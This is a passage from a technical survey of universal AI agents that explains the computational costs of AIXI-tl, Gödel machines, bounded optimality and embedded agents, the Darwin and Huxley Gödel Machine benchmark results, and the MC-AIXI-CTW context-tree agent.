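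The proof filter in step 1 can still leave many policies. A policy that begins with an instruction to claim zero and ignore the rest of its text is valid whatever comes next. If this instruction takes 20 bits, 2^80 policies of 100 bits start with it. A programmer could remove these, but Hutter's bound allows for as many as 2^l remaining policies.

Set-up takes far more computation than the decisions. A proof about a policy has to contain the policy or a description of it, as well as the argument, so Hutter takes l_P to be much larger than l. Even if a 200-bit proof were enough for a 100-bit policy, which is a very generous assumption, set-up would take about 6 × 10^64 steps, as many as 5 × 10^28 decisions would take. The computer only has to do this once, but as with Hutter's search for provably fast programs, nobody could finish it.

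### Keeping the work tapes or starting again

Hutter's report of 2000 describes AIXI-tl as superior to any other agent limited to time t and "space" l. His later text replaces "space" with "length", which is more accurate because l limits the length of a policy's text, not its working memory. A 100-bit policy can fill a million cells of working memory in a million steps, and another million in the next cycle.

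In step 5, every policy continues from where it stopped, so the computer has to keep each policy's work tape. There can be 2^l policies. With l = 100 and one bit per tape, the tapes take up 10^30 bits, about five billion times the capacity of a million 30-terabyte disks. If the policies use all their time to write, the tapes hold up to 10^39 cells after a thousand cycles.

The computer could save this memory by running one policy at a time. It would start each policy from the beginning, replay the whole history, record its claim and action if the claim is the highest so far, and then erase the tape. But in cycle k each policy has to repeat the work of all k cycles, so the decision takes k times as long as it would with stored tapes.

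Even then, the computer needs a list of the policies that passed the proof test, which takes about 2^l bits at one bit per policy. To avoid storing this list, it would have to repeat the proof search in every cycle and run each policy when its proof turns up. Memory would then hold little more than one work tape and the history, but every decision would also include the time needed for the set-up.

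| Method, for l = 100, t = 10^6, l_P = 200 | Memory at cycle 1,000 | Steps for decision 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every work tape | up to 10^39 cells | 10^36 |
| Replay the history, keep the list | about 10^30 bits | 10^39 |
| Replay the history, search the proofs again | about 10^9 cells | at least 10^64 |

AIXI-tl is thus a very short program that needs either an enormous memory or even more time. Restarting adds little computation in Levin search because the time limit doubles in each phase. An agent adds only one cycle at a time, so replaying all the earlier cycles for each new one soon takes a lot of computation.

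A policy also stores what it has learned on the work tapes. Hutter doubts that any practically interesting agent could do without such a store and compute every action afresh. This knowledge does not count towards l. For example, if the environment supplies a megabyte of facts as the first percept, a short policy can read them, provided it contains a short method for interpreting them.

The first percept could even contain special-purpose algorithms, and a policy of a few dozen bits might do little more than run them. Hutter remarks that it would then be cheating to say AIXI-tl had no such algorithms built in. Supplying knowledge as input keeps l small, but someone still has to produce the knowledge, and AIXI-tl still has to run all the other short policies to find the one that uses it well.

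### What "as good as any such policy" guarantees

Hutter summarises the theorem roughly as follows: if any computable solution to the problems of AI exists, AIXI-tl is one. He also writes that if some machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXI-tl will too, though slower by a very large constant factor. Both statements leave out the condition about proofs, which may exclude many of the best policies.

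Hutter admits that for some policies that never overrate themselves, the chosen formal system contains no proof of this, or only proofs longer than l_P. He also admits that a policy may act well without being able to justify a high claim in the available time. A policy that drives a car safely might print a claim of zero in every cycle, because driving does not require it to average rewards over all possible environment programs. AIXI-tl would then follow a worse driver with a higher claim. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a policy can produce good actions without some process of justification, but he grants that this process might not translate into the kind of estimate AIXI-tl requires.

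Another limitation is that AIXI-tl chooses a policy anew in every cycle, so one policy may have to continue a strategy that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's game of chess. He expects few problems when life consists of separate episodes, because a better policy can take over between them. Within an episode, AIXI-tl can do worse than a policy it has already considered.

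Suppose policy A digs for ten cycles and then finds a treasure worth 100, while policy B stays where it is and finds a coin worth 1. The environment's weight doesn't matter here. A claims 100 at first, so AIXI-tl starts digging. In the fifth cycle, A runs out of time before it can compute its claim, which drops to zero. B still claims 1, so AIXI-tl stops digging and collects the coin. All the claims were valid and AIXI-tl followed the highest one in each cycle, but it earned 1 when A on its own would have earned 100. The theorem permits this because it compares the agents' claims in each cycle, not the rewards they end up with.

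A high claim also doesn't guarantee a high reward in the actual environment, because it refers to an average over all environments that fit the history. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Action 1 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 0 does in another. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and either guess would send it to hell in one of them. Any agent would face this problem, not just AIXI-tl, because no amount of computing could supply the missing information.

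In another example, the environment works like a combination lock, and only one of N actions gives a reward. Any agent without prior information can fail N − 1 times. If the right action has no short description, N is about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the environment. When K is 30 bits, that is about a billion attempts. A policy of limited length might have the right combination built in and succeed at once, but AIXI-tl has no basis for choosing it over policies with other combinations. Each attempt takes a cycle of interaction, so a faster computer doesn't reduce this exponential number of attempts, but an earlier percept containing the combination does.

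Hutter applies the same reasoning to robots. A robot that starts with no knowledge may let its battery run down before it has learned to recharge, and after that it can't learn anything. He concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in abilities, perhaps elaborate ones, to survive long enough to learn. Animals have reflexes and innate behaviour, and human children have years of protection. This argument for built-in knowledge would hold even with unlimited computing power.

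### A standard to measure against

Hutter does not offer AIXI-tl as a practical design. In 2000 he noted that people had implemented Levin search despite its factor of 2^l, and thought a direct implementation of AIXI-tl might also succeed in toy environments. By 2003 he wrote that this was possible at best in small toy environments, and that removing the factor without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task". He suggested replacing the exhaustive search for policies and proofs with cleverer methods, such as genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers.

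He argues in its defence that a precise definition of the goal is useful even if nobody can compute it. Researchers might use AIXI as a definition of intelligence from which to derive specialised models, just as they used universal induction to derive practical methods for choosing between statistical models. In his view, the theory reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", though he acknowledges that this moves the problem to a different level without solving it.

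Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent can guide practical research only if it is limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it. Their ε-optimal version of AIXI meets this requirement, and they mention that AIXI has already inspired working applications.

Limit computability is a weak guarantee, however, because an approximation can satisfy it and still be useless for any realistic length of time. AIXI-tl has a definite time bound, but the bound is too large to help an engineer choose between two designs that both have to answer within a second. The theory is more useful for separating what an agent needs to learn from what it needs to compute. The RSA example involves almost no learning and far too much computation, while the combination lock involves far too much learning and almost no computation.

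In practice, Hutter largely agrees with researchers who think that intelligence requires many methods and much explicit knowledge. He recommends using special-purpose algorithms from the start to reduce computation, particularly to simplify what the agent perceives and does. Designers therefore still need to supply specialised components, even for an agent that is universal in principle.

Hutter also considers a more serious possibility, that evolution has stored information in our genes that no simple algorithm could recover in a reasonable time. His extreme case is Chaitin's number Ω, whose first n binary digits contain the answers to 2^n undecidable problems in compressed form. The time needed to compute these digits grows faster than any computable function of n. If human reasoning depended on something like Ω, engineers could copy the information from genes or brains, but they could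 not derive an efficient intelligent program from a short definition such as AIXI's. Hutter gives no evidence that genes contain such information. Even without Ω, ordinary knowledge that took evolution a very long time to collect would also take a lot of computation to find again by search.

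## Gödel machines: rewriting oneself when the rewrite is proved useful

AIXI-tl repeats the same exhaustive comparison of policies at every decision, however much it has learned. Its search procedure is fixed, so it can never remove the factor 2^l from its computation time. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed an agent that can replace any part of its own program, including the part that searches for improvements. It replaces code only after proving that the new program will earn more reward. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

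### The design

The machine runs for a life of T steps. Its initial program has two parts, which share the computing time. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment, and it can be of any kind, from a simple learning algorithm to AIXI-tl. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, starting from axioms that the designer supplies. The axioms describe:

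- how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the program with which the machine starts;
- the cost of each instruction and action, and the inputs that count as reward;
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, along with the rules of probability;
- the goal, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since some programs print their own text.

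The proof searcher applies Levin search to programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what part of the memory currently contains. This keeps invalid steps out. The technique also writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out the rewrite. The machine accepts switchprog when a proof ends in the following "target theorem", where u is the expected future reward:

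u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep the current program at time t₁).

If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until t₁ and then transfers control to switchprog, which can overwrite everything except a few cells reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Keeping the current program means continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the inequality accounts for every rewrite the searcher might find later. The inequality therefore holds only if making the rewrite now is worth more than waiting for another. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense.

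This claim is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests. It compares the rewrite only with waiting, given the present searcher and the remaining lifetime, not with every program the hardware could run. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

The theorem assumes that the goal can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. The axioms must also be true, although the theorem does not list this as a condition. Consistent axioms can include a false claim about the environment, such as that a certain lever always gives a reward. The machine could then prove that a ruinous rewrite is useful.

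### The wait for the first proof

A Gödel machine can act from its first step. Each decision takes the time the current solver needs plus the time given to the proof searcher, whereas AIXI-tl has to run up to 2^l policies.

The search for the first rewrite again has an exponential factor. By the bound for Levin search, finding an l-bit technique that writes the proof in t steps takes up to 4 × 2^l × t steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second finds a 40-bit technique that runs for a million steps within about four seconds, but can take 160 billion years to find a 100-bit technique with the same running time.

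Short techniques can write long proofs, which is an advantage over AIXI-tl's exhaustive proof search. But a technique also has to produce the new program, so the technique's length includes any part of that program that it can't copy from memory or generate by a rule.

Schmidhuber points out that Levin's and Hutter's methods always keep their constant factors, which he says are typically far above 10^1000. A Gödel machine could remove these factors by rewriting its searcher. However, the original searcher, with all its constant factors, must find the first useful proof. Nobody can put an upper limit in advance on how long this will take, because the shortest technique for finding such a proof may be very long or may not exist.

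The first proof can be short when the designer has already put the relevant knowledge of the environment into the axioms. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with AIXI-tl as its solver, in an environment that gives a reward for each press of a lever. With such axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt AIXI-tl's long set-up and start pressing the lever.

### A worked rewrite

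Suppose a machine lives for 10^12 steps and receives a reward of 1 for each job it completes. It splits its computing time equally between a solver, which needs 1,000 steps per job, and a proof searcher. The searcher then finds a rewrite that would cut each job to 500 steps and end the proof search, leaving all the time to the solver. Installing the rewrite would take a million steps.

The steps already spent on the search can't be recovered, so only the remaining R steps matter. Without the rewrite, the machine completes R/2,000 more jobs. With it, the machine completes (R − 10^6)/500. The rewrite is better whenever R is above about 1.3 million, which is true for almost all of the machine's life. The proof only has to show which number is larger, without calculating either.

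It is less clear that the search was worth starting, because a machine that ran only the original solver the whole time would complete a billion jobs.

| When the machine finds the proof | Jobs completed over its whole life |
|---|---|
| After a quarter of its life | 1.63 billion |
| After half | 1.25 billion |
| After two thirds | 1.00 billion |
| After four fifths | 0.80 billion |
| Never | 0.50 billion |

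To break even, the machine has to find the proof within about 670 billion steps, half of which go to the search. If the technique runs for 10,000 steps, the search is certain to reach it in time only if the technique is at most 22 bits long, which is less than three characters. A lifetime a thousand times longer would raise this limit by only ten bits.

The proof also has to show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. Suppose the axioms imply that no program can do a job in fewer than 500 steps. A later rewrite could then save at most the million steps of installation, though the proof still has to rule out that gain. Without this lower bound, the proof would have to account for every faster program the searcher might soon find.

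Designers can shorten the wait by adding useful theorems as axioms, so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems they should add. After its first success, the searcher can also reuse earlier proof techniques, as OOPS reuses earlier programs.

### Objections

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. The machine may therefore have to ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much with such rewrites either. This is fair if people also insist on proof, but engineers adopt many changes because they worked in tests. To the objection that the real world is too uncertain for proofs, he replies that the machine only has to prove a statement about expected reward, and that researchers already prove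 such statements about learning algorithms.

Rewriting the proof searcher raises a harder problem. The new program will rewrite itself again whenever it proves that doing so is useful, so the machine must justify relying on those later proofs. If the new program uses the same axioms, the machine cannot do this by proving that everything the new program proves is true. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that all its own provable statements are true. The machine might be able to justify relying on a program with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

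Schmidhuber holds that later rewrites pose no danger, because the machine makes the first one only if it is provably useful for all the later ones it leads to. But requiring such a proof doesn't guarantee that one exists. A rewrite that leaves the searcher unchanged may be easier to justify, since the machine would then find many of the same later proofs with or without it.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked towards one in papers from 2011 and 2012, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation until agents based on large language models appeared. The best-known of those agents test their rewrites but don't prove anything about them.

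### Defining "best" on a limited computer

The Gödel machine's guarantee depends on the program it starts with. An engineer may instead want to know which program is best for a given computer. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a definition in 1995, called bounded optimality, which Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, restate in terms of policies. Each policy gets a fixed time per interaction, such as 0.01 seconds. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the computer performs a default action. Among the policies that a computer M can run, the bounded-optimal one is

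π* = argmax_π Σ_q p(q) × V(π, q),

where p(q) is the probability of environment q and V(π, q) is the utility that the policy π achieves there.

Suppose a robot is approaching a wall, and its default action is to keep going. One policy calculates the ideal braking force in 0.05 seconds and hits the wall. Another looks up a rough value in 0.005 seconds and stops. The second policy is better by this definition, even though the first would choose the better action if it had more time.

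Orseau and Ring combine this idea with the universal prior and allow policies to rewrite themselves. Their memory limit covers working memory as well as program text, unlike the l in AIXI-tl. They also rank a policy by the reward it would earn if it ran on its own. This would keep a policy that digs for treasure from losing control halfway through if it ran out of time to justify its claim.

Neither definition counts the work of finding the best policy. A Gödel machine uses part of its lifetime to search, but under these definitions the designer has to do the search beforehand, and nobody has a feasible method for it.

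Orseau and Ring then drop the assumption that the agent has a computer of its own. In the real world, an agent's processor and memory are physical objects that other things can damage or improve. In their final definition, the environment computes the agent, can overwrite its code and memory, and determines how much computation it gets. No separate time limit is needed. The designer chooses only an initial program π₁ of at most l bits, and the best choice is the one with the highest V(π₁), where

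V(h) = Σ_π ρ(π | h) × [γ × u(h, π) + V(h, π)].

- h is the history of the agent's states so far.
- ρ(π | h) is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π at the next step.
- u is the utility of the resulting history, and γ is the weight of that step.

Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of l cells and scores 1 for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square protects it longest on average. After the first step, the agent can grow beyond l cells or move elsewhere.

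Orseau and Ring argue that AIXI, AIXI-tl and the Gödel machine, as defined, can't predict or control changes to the device that computes them. Schmidhuber, however, had suggested that his Gödel machine might prove that it should spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware. To do so, it would need axioms about how new hardware could take over the computation, but his basic design treats the hardware as fixed.

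No embedded agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments, either. For any program, some environment checks for its code and gives it no reward, while giving every other program full reward. The definition depends on ρ, a model of the world the agent will run in, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof because, they argue, nobody can in practice prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. A new testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Their system therefore tests each rewrite on a benchmark of programming tasks.

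The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a short Python program through which a language model can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

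Agents with high scores and few working children are more likely to be chosen as parents. An agent that solves 30% of the tasks and has no working children gets slightly more weight than one that solves 50% and has four. This keeps weaker agents available as starting points. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The scores below come from subsets of each.

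| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version without an archive. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system's run on Polyglot three times with similar results, but report only one run on SWE-bench.

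The successful rewrites were ordinary engineering, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and picking the best. Even a 1,000-character patch is 8,000 bits long, far too long for Levin search to find. The system needed only 80 attempts because the language model could already write plausible code, and about half of the new agents worked. The model's weights stay frozen, and the $22,000 does not include the cost of training it.

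The choice of model can matter more than the rewriting. On Polyglot, the system ran with OpenAI's o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the starting agent's score from 14.2% to 35.6%, a bigger gain than all the rewriting had produced. With the new model, the rewritten agent scored only 1.2 points higher than the starting agent. The gains from rewriting carried over much better on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting agent and 59.5% with the rewritten one.

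Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They instead rate an agent by the share of tests that its clade (the agent and all its descendants) passes. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this rating correlated at 0.78 with the best score among later descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin system's rating.

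Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true long-term value of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's score counts and that the Gödel machine's proofs use no resources. The last assumption removes the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine, and the real system can only estimate each clade's value.

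Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, their system reached 56.7% in 517 processor-hours, while the Darwin system reached 53.3% in 1,231 hours. The scores differ by only two tasks, so the saving in time is the clearer result. In a longer run on all 500 tasks with GPT-5-mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 related tasks that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent.

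The SWE-bench scores are less reliable than they first appeared. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. It reported that at least 59.4% of them, about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. Prior exposure alone is unlikely to explain the gains, since the language model was the same before and after the rewriting. Another weakness of the Darwin system is that the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests, although Zhang and colleagues inspected the code and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

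Several successors to the Darwin system appeared in 2026. The Darwin system uses a fixed procedure to choose parents and keep the archive, and its designers supply the instructions for proposing changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent edit how it generates future changes and extends the method beyond coding. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of the archive by letting agents compare their own attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another line handled a task they failed. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same agent code reached 96.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Polyglot also guided the search, so these scores may overstate how well the agent would do on new tasks, although Liu and colleagues report gains on other benchmarks.

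## MC-AIXI-CTW: a universal agent made to run by narrowing its hypotheses

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) made AIXI practical to run by giving up most of its hypotheses, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine later became practical by giving up proofs. The paper's agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's average over all programs with an average over models called prediction suffix trees. For each decision, it samples a limited number of futures instead of going through them all. It ran on a workstation and learned several simple games without being told the rules.

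### Averaging over suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree gives the probability of the next bit from the most recent bits. In one small tree, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the tree also uses the bit before it, and the probability is 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0. Each of these three cases is a leaf. Other trees use more of the preceding bits, and the number can vary from leaf to leaf.

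A tree of depth at most D is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees of depth at most D − 1. The number of possible trees is therefore N(D) = N(D − 1)² + 1, starting from N(0) = 1. This gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for D = 1 to 5.

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, averages the predictions of all these trees exactly. The computer keeps a single tree with a node for every context, meaning every run of up to D recent bits. Each node records how many zeros (a) and ones (b) have followed its context, and estimates the probability of another 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying such estimates for all the bits seen at a node gives their joint probability, K. The computer then works upwards from the bottom of the tree with the formula

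P(node) = ½ × K(node) + ½ × P(left child) × P(right child),

where P equals K at the bottom. The first half covers trees that stop at this node, and the second half covers trees that look one bit further back. Larger trees get less weight because each choice to stop or continue halves it, much as each extra bit of program length does under the universal prior.

With the string 010101010 and a depth of 1, there are only two models, one that ignores the previous bit and one that uses it. The first 0 serves as context, which leaves four ones and four zeros to predict.

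- The root has seen four of each, so its K is 0.00107.
- After a 0, the next bit was a 1 all four times, which gives K = 0.273. After a 1, it was a 0 all four times, which also gives 0.273. Their product is 0.0748.

The two models started with equal weight, but the one that uses the last bit is now 70 times as probable. It gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is a 1, while the other gives 0.5. The weighted average is 0.894.

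Each new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to a leaf, so the work per bit is proportional to the tree's depth.

| Depth | Trees averaged | Nodes stored, at most | Nodes updated per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 63 | 6 |
| 32 | a number with about 760 million digits | 8.6 billion | 33 |

In practice the computer adds a node only when its context first occurs, so it stores far fewer nodes at large depths.

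### Why this works for trees and not for programs

Of the 458,330 trees at depth 5, one is a single leaf. Each of the others combines one of 677 left subtrees with one of 677 right subtrees. The left subtree predicts only the bits that follow a 1, and the right subtree those that follow a 0. A tree's probability for the whole history is therefore the product of its two subtrees' probabilities, and its prior weight factorises in the same way. The computer can add up the weighted probabilities of the left subtrees, do the same for the right, and multiply the totals, just as (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd. This replaces a sum of 458,329 terms with two sums of 677, and the same shortcut works at every node further down.

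The prior can differ from the one Willems and his colleagues used. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) lets users directly express preferences about the shape of the tree, for example for particular contexts, and still uses the same factorisation to compute exact averages without listing the trees.

Arbitrary programs don't divide like this. A program can use every earlier bit to predict each later one, and changing one instruction can change all of its output. Because programs have no interchangeable halves that handle separate parts of the history, the sum over them can't be factored into smaller sums, and in general a computer has to run each program to find out what it predicts. Even moderately larger classes of tree models can lose the advantage. Veness and colleagues mention three for which prediction takes time exponential in the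 depth.

Di Franco (2010), in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, tried to keep a universal class of hypotheses by using recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back into themselves and can in principle imitate any Turing machine. His algorithm draws a random sample of networks instead of listing programs. But the sample size he suggests doubles with each added parameter, and he acknowledges that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network. He gave no experimental results.

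### Planning by sampling

The work of exhaustive planning also grows exponentially with the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. In one of the test tasks, a four-by-four grid, the agent has four actions and can receive two different percepts, so looking twelve cycles ahead means considering 8^12 futures, or about 69 billion. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in programs that play Go. Each simulation goes as follows.

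1. Starting from the current history, choose an action by a formula that favours high average reward so far but also actions tried only rarely.
2. Draw a percept from the context trees, one bit at a time, and update the trees as if it had really arrived.
3. Repeat until the simulation reaches a situation not yet explored, then choose random actions up to the horizon.
4. Add up the rewards, update the averages along the path, and undo the changes to the context trees.

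After the simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, the averages would converge to the values that exhaustive planning gives for the same model.

The context includes the agent's own actions, but the trees don't predict them. The agent uses one context tree for each bit of a percept, so it needs 24 trees for its largest task, a version of Pac-Man. In that task, each decision uses 500 simulations of four cycles each, which takes about five million node updates and about as many again to undo them. With five million steps, AIXI-tl could run each 22-bit policy for one step.

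### Results

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. They first let it learn while taking some random actions, then measured its average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles without random actions. It came close to the best possible score on eight of the tasks, using the resources listed in the table.

| Task | Tree depth | Training cycles | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward |
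|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 32 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 96 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| Four-by-four grid | 96 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
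| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards that involves bluffing. Against an opponent who plays perfectly, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the agent's score matches this after rounding. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moves at random and a win earns 2. Since a win takes at least three moves, no agent can average more than 0.67 per move.

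The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. The scissors rounds average zero reward, and the paper rounds, one in four, are certain wins, so the average reward is 0.25 per round, exactly what the agent earned.

Veness and colleagues concluded that, on most of their eight tasks, an accurate model was more important than planning several steps ahead. When they replaced the tree search with a simpler method that tries each first action and then acts at random, the score barely changed on six tasks. On the other two, it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 in the extended tiger task. In the tiger task, the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting down, then stand up, and then open the door that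 hides gold rather than the tiger.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task in the comparison. U-Tree keeps a small set of states and splits them when statistical tests suggest it should. These tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it has to list every possible percept in each cycle, which made tic-tac-toe infeasible. However, both U-Tree and Active-LZ act on stored estimates of future reward without searching, so on small tasks they usually need less computation per decision.

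Pac-Man was the hardest test. The game has a 17 by 17 maze, four ghosts and about 10^60 possible states. The agent saw only 16 bits per cycle, which showed nearby walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of food, and whether a power pill was active. Over 250,000 cycles it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors. Its score kept rising with more experience and more simulations, but nobody knows the best possible score.

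Veness and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory and did not report how much of it the agent used. Over the 250,000 cycles of Pac-Man, the 24 trees can gain at most about 650 million nodes, while a single full tree of depth 96 would have 1.6 × 10^29. The counts in these nodes store what the agent has learned. Memory grows as new contexts occur, but the time per decision stays the same because the agent never has to replay its history. The counts can also be used on new data without further learning. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) builds a context tree from one stretch of data, freezes it and uses it to score another.

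### The price of the narrower class

The agent's guarantees apply to environments where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles and the rules never change. If the trees are deep enough, the total squared error of its predictions in these environments grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles. In other environments, the agent may never learn a very simple pattern. For example, a short program can print the digits of pi, but a suffix tree that uses only the last 96 bits predicts them no better than guessing.

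Some rules fit into a suffix tree but take far too long to learn. Suppose each observation contains two random ten-bit numbers, followed by a bit that shows whether they are equal. A program of a few lines can express this rule. A suffix tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 matching pairs and about 10,000 more leaves for the rest. A given matching pair turns up once in about a million observations, and the agent can't apply what it has learned about one pair to another, so it would need millions of cycles to learn them all. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

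Hutter (2012) wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the same agent adapted to all these tasks "without providing any domain knowledge". The agent was not given the rules of the games, but the experimenters chose how to encode the percepts, and they set the tree depth, planning horizon and exploration rate separately for each task. A Pac-Man cycle takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 covers less than four cycles. If the agent had received the pixels of the screen instead of 16 well-chosen bits, a single frame would have been much too long for its trees.

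AIXI explores by weighing the value of new information, which requires a long planning horizon. MC-AIXI-CTW planned only two to twelve cycles ahead, so it was also programmed to explore by acting at random some of the time.

One proposed extension replaces the last D bits with D yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether two numbers are equal. The averaging method would work as before. With the equality question available, comparing two ten-bit numbers needs only two leaves. But the designer has to supply the right questions, and so takes on part of the learning problem.

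### Is it universal induction, specialised?

Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov argued in 2014 that practical learning methods are universal induction specialised to a class of problems. In computer science, specialising a program means fixing one of its inputs and simplifying what remains. For example, a program that computes x^n becomes x × x when n is fixed at 2.

*Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization* (2018) applies this to learning. Let S(μ, x) be a slow program that does induction on data x using hypotheses written for a machine μ, which need not be universal. Fixing μ and simplifying S should give a faster program that returns the same answers for that machine.

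Context tree weighting fits this description well. If μ is a machine that can only run suffix trees, S would list every tree, weight each one by the length of its code, and average their predictions. Context tree weighting computes exactly the same average in far less time. The planning half fits less well, because a limited number of simulations only approximates exhaustive planning.

The example also shows that restricting the agent to a fixed class of hypotheses isn't enough to make it run. A computer that listed the suffix trees of depth 32 one by one would never finish. The factorisation makes the computation feasible, and people found it by studying the structure of trees. The theory doesn't predict which classes have such a shortcut, and almost any learning method that weighs hypotheses counts as specialised universal induction for some machine. The theory is therefore more useful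 for describing successful methods than for finding new ones.

### Later agents

Some later work changed how such agents explore. Aslanides's demonstration website *AIXIjs* presents several variants that use a chosen class of environments and usually plan by tree search. One draws an environment at random according to its current probability, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. Others earn reward for gaining information. A third kind always acts as if the simplest environment not yet ruled out were the true one. This works poorly when the true environment is random, because chance events rarely rule out an environment completely.

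Another line of work, feature reinforcement learning, groups histories into a small number of states. Hutter proved in 2014 that every environment has such a grouping that allows nearly optimal behaviour, but the proof doesn't give a way to learn it.

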